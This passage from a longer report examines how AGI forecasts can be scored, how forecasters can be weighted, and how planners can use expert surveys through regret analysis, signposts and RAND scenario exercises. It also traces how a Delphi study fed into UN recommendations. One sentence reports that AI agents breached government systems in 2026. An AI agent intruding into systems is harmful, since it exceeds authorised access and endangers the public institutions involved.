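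Todd scored the forecasts in October 2026, before many of their deadlines, which is a serious weakness. A forecast for December that is too low can be proved wrong as soon as AI exceeds it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until December. An early count will therefore overstate the share of forecasts that were too low. This bias can't explain results as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it matters for close results such as the one on revenue.

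There are also few questions, and they aren't independent. A better model raises scores in both mathematics and programming and probably brings in revenue too, so five results in the same direction are weaker evidence than they seem. Todd mostly compares single numbers with outcomes, which gives forecasters little credit for expressing uncertainty. He was also scoring his own forecasts, although he is open about his misses.

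His verdict on company leaders is the hardest to check. He suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a reader should have expected it in six to 18 months, up to three times as long as promised. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Allowing three times as long would give that prediction until the end of 2027 to come true.

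At least one detailed forecast, the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress toward superintelligence than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who were grading their own work because both had helped with the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the progress that the scenario expected in a year takes about 18 months. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The two exercises are compatible because *AI 2027* predicted much faster progress than most forecasts did, and actual progress fell in between.

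### Scoring a probability

A fairer method would score the probabilities themselves. The usual tool is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question it is:

> Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

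The LEAP expert who gave a 60% chance of a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Someone who said 81% scores 0.04, and someone who said 30% scores 0.49. If there had been no solution by the end of 2040, the scores would have been 0.36, 0.66 and 0.09.

Forecasters get the best expected score by giving their honest opinion. If someone believes the chance is q but reports p, the score they should expect is:

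> q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on what they report, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Exaggerating to get attention or adjusting an answer to seem sensible makes the expected score worse.

A single question is still a poor test of forecasting skill. Suppose the true chance of an event is 60%. Ann says 60% and Bob says 81%. Ann is the better forecaster, but Bob gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. With about 60 unrelated questions of this kind, Ann would come out ahead about 95% of the time, but nobody has that many unrelated questions about AI that have already resolved.

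### Why nobody has scored foresight networks on AGI

No foresight network has published a score for its members' opinions on AGI, mainly because the deadlines haven't arrived. The Atlantic Council asked its respondents whether they expected AGI by 2036, and Elon University asked its experts about 2040. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting in general, so futurists share this problem with other forecasters.

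These surveys will be hard to score even after their forecast dates pass, because neither asked for a percentage. To score Elon's question, someone must also decide whether scientists agree that AGI exists.

Asking only for the year by which AGI is 50% likely also doesn't show which respondents are better forecasters. In David Wood's 2023 survey, respondents could choose three years, which meant giving AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2026. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so all respondents get the same score on their own dates, however early or late those are. To compare their accuracy, an organiser has to ask everyone for the probability of AGI by the same year.

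Organisers would also need to record who gave which answer and keep those records until the questions resolve. They can identify respondents by code to avoid publishing names. A network that polls the same members each year could have its first scores within twelve months if it started now and added some questions with short deadlines.

### From short questions to AGI

Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to AGI. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on geopolitical questions, and in Todd's scoring they did worse on AI than the AI experts did. A good record on one subject may therefore not transfer to another, even over the same period.

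Small errors also grow with time. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI's time horizon on software tasks doubles every six months and another thinks it doubles every four, both starting from 1.5 hours. After eight months they expect 3.8 hours and 6 hours. After five years they expect about 1,500 hours and 49,000 hours, a factor of 32 apart. If the measurements are noisy, a test at eight months might not clearly show which forecast is more accurate.

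Long-range forecasts may also require different judgments from short-range ones. A forecaster can often predict next year's benchmark results by extending a trend. To forecast AGI, the same forecaster has to judge whether the trend will continue, whether current systems lack something essential, and what will count as AGI. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, AGI may depend on insight, while next year's benchmark results depend mostly on effort.

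A record on short-range questions is still better than none. A group that has expected progress too late on nearly every question for two years has some reason to move its long-range forecasts earlier, unless it can explain why the next few years will be different. Doing this mechanically is risky, because in 1964 experts who had just watched computers improve very quickly wrongly expected the IQ machine by 1990.

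### Weighting respondents by test questions

If some respondents forecast better than others, an organiser could give their answers more weight. Gordon and Helmer already worried that less informed panellists were diluting the best ones' answers. They suggested that respondents rate their own competence on each question, but recognised that one person's "very competent" might be another's "fairly". Confidence can also mislead, as it did in the 2022 survey of language researchers.

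Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that tests competence instead. The organiser adds perhaps ten to twenty questions whose answers the organiser knows, or soon will, but the respondents don't. Respondents answer each with three numbers: a low value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

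The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands. Over 20 questions, the true answer should fall below a well-calibrated person's low value about once, between the low and middle values about nine times, between the middle and high values about nine times, and above the high value about once. Cooke's calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance.

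| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Respondent A | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Respondent B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.00001 |

Respondent B was supposedly 90% sure of each range, but 11 of the 20 ranges missed the true value. A respondent could avoid such misses by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The product is the respondent's weight, except that anyone whose calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off gets zero weight. B would get almost no weight even with ranges much narrower than A's.

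If the test questions in a survey about AGI covered only benchmark scores, they would favour people who follow benchmarks. They could also cover how much a large company will report spending on data centres in its next accounts, or what share of firms will report using AI in the next official survey. Questions about the future are safer than questions about obscure facts, because respondents can look those facts up.

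The method often gives most of the weight to a handful of people, which is awkward for a membership organisation and risky if those people did well partly by luck. It would be sensible to publish the weighted and unweighted results side by side. The choice between them hardly matters if they differ by two years, but if they differ by twenty, readers need to know whose answers caused the gap.

Weighting forecasts can't correct an error that every forecaster shares. On FrontierMath, Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel but still forecast about a third of the score that AI reached. Every forecast was below 94%, and a weighted average can't exceed the highest forecast in it, so no set of weights could have produced the right answer.

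## How planners can use the answers

A survey of foresight practitioners may help a minister decide what to do, even though it can't give a reliable date for AGI. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed methods at RAND for planning under deep uncertainty. According to Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006), they asked which actions today would serve long-term interests, rather than "What will the future bring?", which they rejected as unanswerable.

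### Where practitioners' opinions help

Practitioners can point out scenarios that a plan has missed. A planner can consider a scenario even if only one respondent thinks of it, so a skewed sample does less harm here than in a count of opinions. In the Millennium Project's Delphi study, for example, respondents warned that suddenly turning off an AGI could be deadly in a hospital. A health ministry should check its plans against that possibility. The scenarios respondents suggest won't cover everything, though, because people who read the same books tend to overlook the same things.

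Planners can also use the answers to find gaps in readiness, because futurists know something about their own organisations and other people can check what they report. Suppose 60 futurists from 60 government departments answer a survey, and 40 of them can't name anyone responsible for planning for much more capable AI. Those 40 departments have a possible gap to look into, even if the departments that didn't reply are well prepared.

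Respondents' reasons are useful because a planner can judge an argument without knowing how many people hold it. A survey organiser can make them more useful by asking what would change each respondent's mind. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 might bring that forward to 2045 if an AI system ran a small company for a year without help. The planner could then use that event as a *signpost*, an observable event chosen in advance as the trigger for revising a plan.

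### Where they don't

A planner shouldn't use the same survey to fix a date. Among AI researchers, changing the target and the surrounding questions moved the forecast date by 69 years, so a ministry that treats a survey's median as a deadline is basing its plans partly on how the questionnaire was designed.

Surveys don't give planners a usable probability either. In the Atlantic Council survey, 58% of respondents expected AGI by 2036, but that doesn't mean there is a 58% chance of it happening by then. Even if a survey asks for percentages, respondents can make similar errors, so hundreds of answers may be only as informative as a handful of independent ones. No foresight network has a record of AGI forecasts, scored against outcomes, that would show how to correct for these errors.

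Practitioners' opinions are least useful for showing that a risk is small. Experience gives people almost no feedback on rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, that rises to 99%. People who have lived through ten years without a disaster can't tell which risk they faced, even if a hundred of them agree that it was tiny. Opinion can't prove that a risk is large either, but a planner needs much less evidence to investigate a risk than to dismiss it.

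### Definitions and lead time in RAND's exercises

Surveys can also expose clashing definitions before they distort a decision. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants advise the US president during an invented crisis, show why this is useful. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American AI company had crossed a threshold that it claimed was AGI and wanted government support.

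Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold China's back, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

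Predd and colleagues don't give the number of participants on each side. They also didn't assign definitions at random, so people who already wanted an aggressive response may have chosen a definition that supported it. These six runs are part of a wider programme, which Rich Girven of RAND counts as 52 sessions across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, so about 13 people took part on average.

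A planner can use two survey questions to check whether people disagree about how to respond to AGI because they mean different things by it. The first is what an AI system would have to do to count as AGI, and the second is what the respondent's organisation should do in the year after such a system appears. If people who want opposite responses also have different systems in mind, the planner should specify one system and ask the second question again, which may remove some of the disagreement.

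### RAND's advice on forecasts

RAND's March 2026 review of AGI forecasting, by Sarma and colleagues, has the most detailed advice on using forecasts in planning. Language models drafted the review, and the researchers who checked the draft corrected some citations to nonexistent papers but missed at least two errors about surveys, neither of which much affects the advice. The review repeats Armstrong and Sotala's finding, based on a spreadsheet error, that experts' predictions resembled everyone else's. It also describes the 2116 date for full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, although Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore adoption.

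The researchers want planners to use forecasts to build scenarios rather than optimise a plan around one date. They compare this to how military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible, would matter enormously and would be hard to handle unprepared. Similarly, a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2030 can deserve a plan even if most of the planners expect AGI in 2045.

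They also think that forecasts have had little influence partly because they don't show how a decision would change the outcome. A forecast of a 20% chance of mass unemployment by 2035 doesn't help a minister choose between policies. Two forecasts, one assuming that the government expands retraining and one assuming that it doesn't, would be more useful. Foresight organisations could easily ask for both.

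Their ranking of the available signals puts the direction in which forecasts have moved well above the dates themselves:

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | More computing power doesn't guarantee more capable AI |
| Investment in AI | High | Investors can be wrong together |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary, and the forecasters may be a biased group |
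| Steady gains from larger models | Medium | The pattern may break if methods change |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move them a lot |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | No agreement across disciplines |

The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts when AGI will arrive. The "high" rating for the shift toward earlier forecasts may be generous. Sarma and colleagues base it on agreement among several independent methods, but they acknowledge elsewhere that forecasters and AI companies share social networks, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Still, a shift is better evidence than a date, because even if the answers to a question are always ten years too early, a change in them can correctly show that people have changed their minds.

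### A decision that doesn't depend on the date

Suppose a national employment agency has to decide how to prepare for AI that can do most desk work. It can wait, prepare in stages or prepare fully now. Staged preparation might mean upgrading the benefits system and drafting emergency legislation, while full preparation adds thousands of staff and training places. The costs below are invented and include both preparation and the harm from being unprepared. "Early" means before 2035.

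| Option | Cost if AGI comes early | Cost if AGI comes late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Staged preparation | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Full preparation | 20 | 40 | 40 |

*Regret* is how much more an option costs than the best option for the future that actually happens. If AGI comes early, full preparation has the lowest cost, 20, so the regret is 80 for waiting and 20 for staged preparation. If AGI comes late, waiting has the lowest cost, 0, so the regret is 10 for staged preparation and 40 for full preparation. Staged preparation therefore has the smallest maximum regret, 20.

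An agency that is willing to use probabilities can compare expected costs instead. If p is the probability that AGI comes early, they are:

> Wait: 100p
>
> Staged preparation: 40p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 30p
>
> Full preparation: 20p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 20p

Waiting and staged preparation cost the same when 100p = 10 + 30p, which gives p = 1/7, or about 14%. Staged and full preparation cost the same when 10 + 30p = 40 − 20p, which gives p = 60%. Staged preparation is cheapest when p is between these two values.

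Suppose one of the agency's advisers puts the chance of early AGI at 20% and another at 50%. At 20%, the expected costs are 20 for waiting, 16 for staged preparation and 36 for full preparation. At 50%, they are 50, 25 and 30. Staged preparation has the lowest expected cost in both cases, so both advisers should recommend it and the agency can start without settling their dispute.

Choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret ignores probability, which is a serious drawback. If everyone agreed that early AGI had only a 2% chance, waiting would have an expected cost of 2 and staged preparation 10.6, but planners using this rule would still choose staged preparation. The rule is most useful when people can't agree on even a rough range of probabilities.

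### When the dispute does matter

The result depends on staged preparation working fairly well if AGI comes early. If the half-finished measures are little use in a sudden crisis, and the cost in that case is 70 instead of 40, staged preparation is the cheapest option only between 25% and 37.5%.

| Chance of early AGI | Wait | Staged preparation | Full preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | **20** | 22 | 36 |
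| 35% | 35 | **31** | 33 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | **30** |

The first adviser should now recommend waiting and the second full preparation. If the agency gives their views equal weight, it will use 35% and choose staged preparation, at an expected cost of 31. If it could find out which adviser was right before choosing, it would expect to pay 20 half the time and 30 the other half, an average of 25. Settling the dispute is therefore worth up to 6. With the original costs it was worth nothing, because the agency would have made the same choice whichever adviser was right.

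The regret rule also gives a different answer. Staged preparation now has a maximum regret of 50, so full preparation wins with 40.

An organiser could therefore help the agency more by asking practitioners what its programmes would require than by asking them again when they expect AGI. The agency's own staff can estimate how long it takes to train a caseworker, and a futurist who has seen similar programmes fail may know why half-finished ones don't work. These answers can be wrong too, but the agency can check many of them against past programmes.

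### Choosing signposts

Staged preparation needs rules for moving to the next stage. Sarma and colleagues propose, for example, reconsidering plans that assume AGI is far away once AI can complete multi-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Planners can track the first signpost using METR's measure of the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, which was about three hours in May 2026. If a project of several weeks means at least 80 hours of work, the measure has to double between four and five times. That would take until about September 2028 if it doubles every six months, or until about the end of 2027 if it doubles every four. Forecasters who disagree about which rate is right would differ by only nine months on this signpost, even though their predictions for AI in 2031 would be very far apart. METR's test tasks may be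 tidier than real projects, so planners should also look for companies that hand over such work to AI.

The second trigger is harder to use because only the AI companies can measure it well. Sarma and colleagues recognise that companies may not want to share the figure. A ministry that adopts this trigger as a signpost needs a way to get the figure, such as a reporting agreement.

Sarma and colleagues also caution against treating indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think people can't specify the right thresholds and responses far enough in advance. A sensible compromise is to require a named official to review the plan within, say, 30 days of AI reaching the signpost, but let the official leave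 it unchanged.

The right kind of signpost also depends on the policy. Security measures need signposts based on what AI can do, while help for workers can use signposts from the labour market. Even so, the agency can't wait for redundancies before it builds the system that pays benefits, because building it takes years of legislation and administration, as Sarma and colleagues point out.

Researchers at RAND and Metaculus have developed a method called integrated strategic forecasting, which combines scenarios with forecasts. A team writes scenarios in the usual way, then breaks each into the forces that drive it and the signs that it is happening. The team turns the signs into questions with clear answers and deadlines, and keeps those whose answers would be most useful for the decision. Forecasters give probabilities, which the team uses to update the scenarios. If the answer to a question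 contradicts an important assumption, the team reconsiders the scenario. The method is still exploratory, so its advantage over ordinary scenario planning is unproven, but it gives futurists and forecasters each the work they do best.

The employment agency can test whether a signpost is worth following. Suppose a particular sign has a 60% chance of appearing by 2028 if AGI is coming early, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the agency's new estimate of the chance of early AGI:

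| Estimate today | If the sign appears by 2028 | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 11% |
| 40% | 67% | 25% |

With the original costs, the thresholds are 14% and 60%. An agency that starts at 40% should move to full preparation if the sign appears and otherwise continue in stages. One that starts at 20% should continue in stages if the sign appears and otherwise stop spending. The sign is worth following in both cases, provided the costs haven't changed much by 2028. A sign that left both agencies between the thresholds whether or not it appeared wouldn't affect what they did.

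### Does planning for every future avoid priorities?

A finance minister could object that preparing for many futures is a way to avoid choosing between them. In the example, staged preparation costs 10 even if AGI comes late. A government that prepared this way for ten possible disruptions, none of which happened soon, would spend 100, as much as it would lose by being completely unprepared for early AGI.

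Sarma and colleagues take this objection seriously. They point out that anyone can justify almost any safety spending by citing an unlikely catastrophe, and that this spending leaves less money for present problems. Premature regulation also does harm that is hard to see, such as preventing research from starting.

They reply that planners should give priority to measures that help in most of the futures they consider. A benefits system that can handle three times the usual number of claims would also help in an ordinary recession, while a two-year retraining course for a desk job helps only if AI doesn't take over that job too soon. The agency should therefore fund the benefits system first, even if it doesn't know when AGI will come. By contrast, two other RAND analysts, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*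 that the United States should give priority to avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AGI development takes, and to keeping as many options open as possible.

This answers the objection for measures that are useful anyway, but not for expensive ones that make sense only if AGI comes early. For those, someone has to estimate how likely early AGI is, and the government has to compare the spending with other uses of the money.

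### From a Delphi study to the United Nations

Publishing survey forecasts can also change what happens. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts that AGI will arrive soon can attract money and talent to AI, which may bring AGI closer, while forecasts of a later arrival can make governments complacent. Their example is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the whole industry planned around. If a high estimate of a risk leads governments to reduce that risk, the estimate may later look too high even though it was reasonable.

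The Millennium Project's study reached policymakers by an unusually direct route. The Millennium Project reports that the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents, asked Jerome Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on AGI on the basis of the study. The panel's nine members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Mariana Todorova, who helped write the study's scenarios.

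In May 2025 the panel sent its report to the President of the General Assembly. The report recommended a special session on AGI, a global observatory, a certification system, and consideration of a UN convention and agency, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). The Delphi study's questions had already assumed a UN agency much like the one the panel later wanted considered, though only 46% of respondents rated such an agency's likely effectiveness as high or very high. Glenn led both projects and had called for a UN role before the panel existed, so the similarity doesn't prove that the survey led to the recommendations.

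The report's source then became less clear. NDTV's headline, *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*, attributes the warning to the UN, although the panel's members took part in a personal capacity. In March 2026 the Club of Rome, an international group of thinkers concerned with global problems, published its *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*, which supported the report and repeated the call for a special session. Glenn signed the letter and also briefed the Council of Presidents in May. An official who came across the study, the panel's report, the letter and the briefing separately might count four sources, although Glenn had a part in all of them.

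The briefing also shows how a survey result can change as people repeat it. A slide in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026) states that half of AI researchers surveyed see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from an inability to control AI, and credits a "Center for Human Technology survey". The figure appears to come from an AI Impacts survey that the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, made famous. The slide leaves out that AI Impacts asked about permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and that the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance varied with the wording in the 2023 survey.

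All this has had limited effect on what the UN does. Bengio co-chairs the UN's separate 40-member scientific panel on AI. In a message that Glenn included in the briefing, Bengio wrote that the panel had no working group on AGI and that its members worried much more about current harms, inequality and human rights. Both academics and people linked to industry had resisted discussing more hypothetical dangers.

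Governments have since paid more attention to AI, though probably more because of incidents than surveys. In the General Assembly debate of autumn 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022 (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). On 23 September, after AI agents had breached government systems, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The American representative warned at the meeting that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which the panel had recommended.

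### Expert judgement in the European report

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), which calls for a European preparedness plan, uses expert opinion more cautiously. It concludes that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, and that Europe isn't ready. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work.

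The European researchers start with a review by Todd of forecasts from five groups: AI company leaders, AI researchers, Metaculus users, superforecasters and a forecasting team called Samotsvety. None of these groups is made up of foresight practitioners. The European researchers note that company leaders have an interest in early dates but also see new models first. They warn against treating the AI researchers' figures as precise, because the AI researchers contradicted themselves and were repeatedly surprised by progress.

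A 2023 review by the research group Epoch AI covers "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. It combined forecasts from explicit models in one group and forecasts based on people's judgement in another.

| Chance of transformative AI | Models | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 8% | 25% |
| By 2050 | 27% | 57% |
| By 2100 | 54% | 88% |

Negele and colleagues find these figures broadly consistent with Todd's review. However, both Todd's review and Epoch's judgement column draw on Metaculus, Samotsvety and an AI Impacts survey. The two reviews agree partly because they count some of the same people, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if their sources were separate.

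The European report supplements opinion by examining whether a shortage of data, computing power or better algorithms is likely to stop progress before AGI. It finds that growth in computing power may slow because of limits on electricity and finance, but it finds no clear barrier that makes AGI implausible in the near term. This check would be useful even if all the forecasters had based their views on the same sources.

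The window of 2030 to 2040 is earlier than both of Epoch's medians, which fall in the mid-2040s and the 2080s, and it has no probability attached. It means only that AGI in that period is plausible enough to plan for. The Centre for Future Generations' summary of *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* calls the range "one plausible scenario rather than a precise forecast". Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, was less cautious in a 2025 budget speech that the report quotes. She recalled an earlier belief that AI would approach human reasoning around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

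Negele and colleagues ask von der Leyen to commission an AGI Preparedness Report, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. They want a politically prominent lead author to deliver it, ideally within six months. This keeps Europe from committing large sums based on uncertain forecasts, but leaves the hardest choices about priorities to whoever writes the new report.
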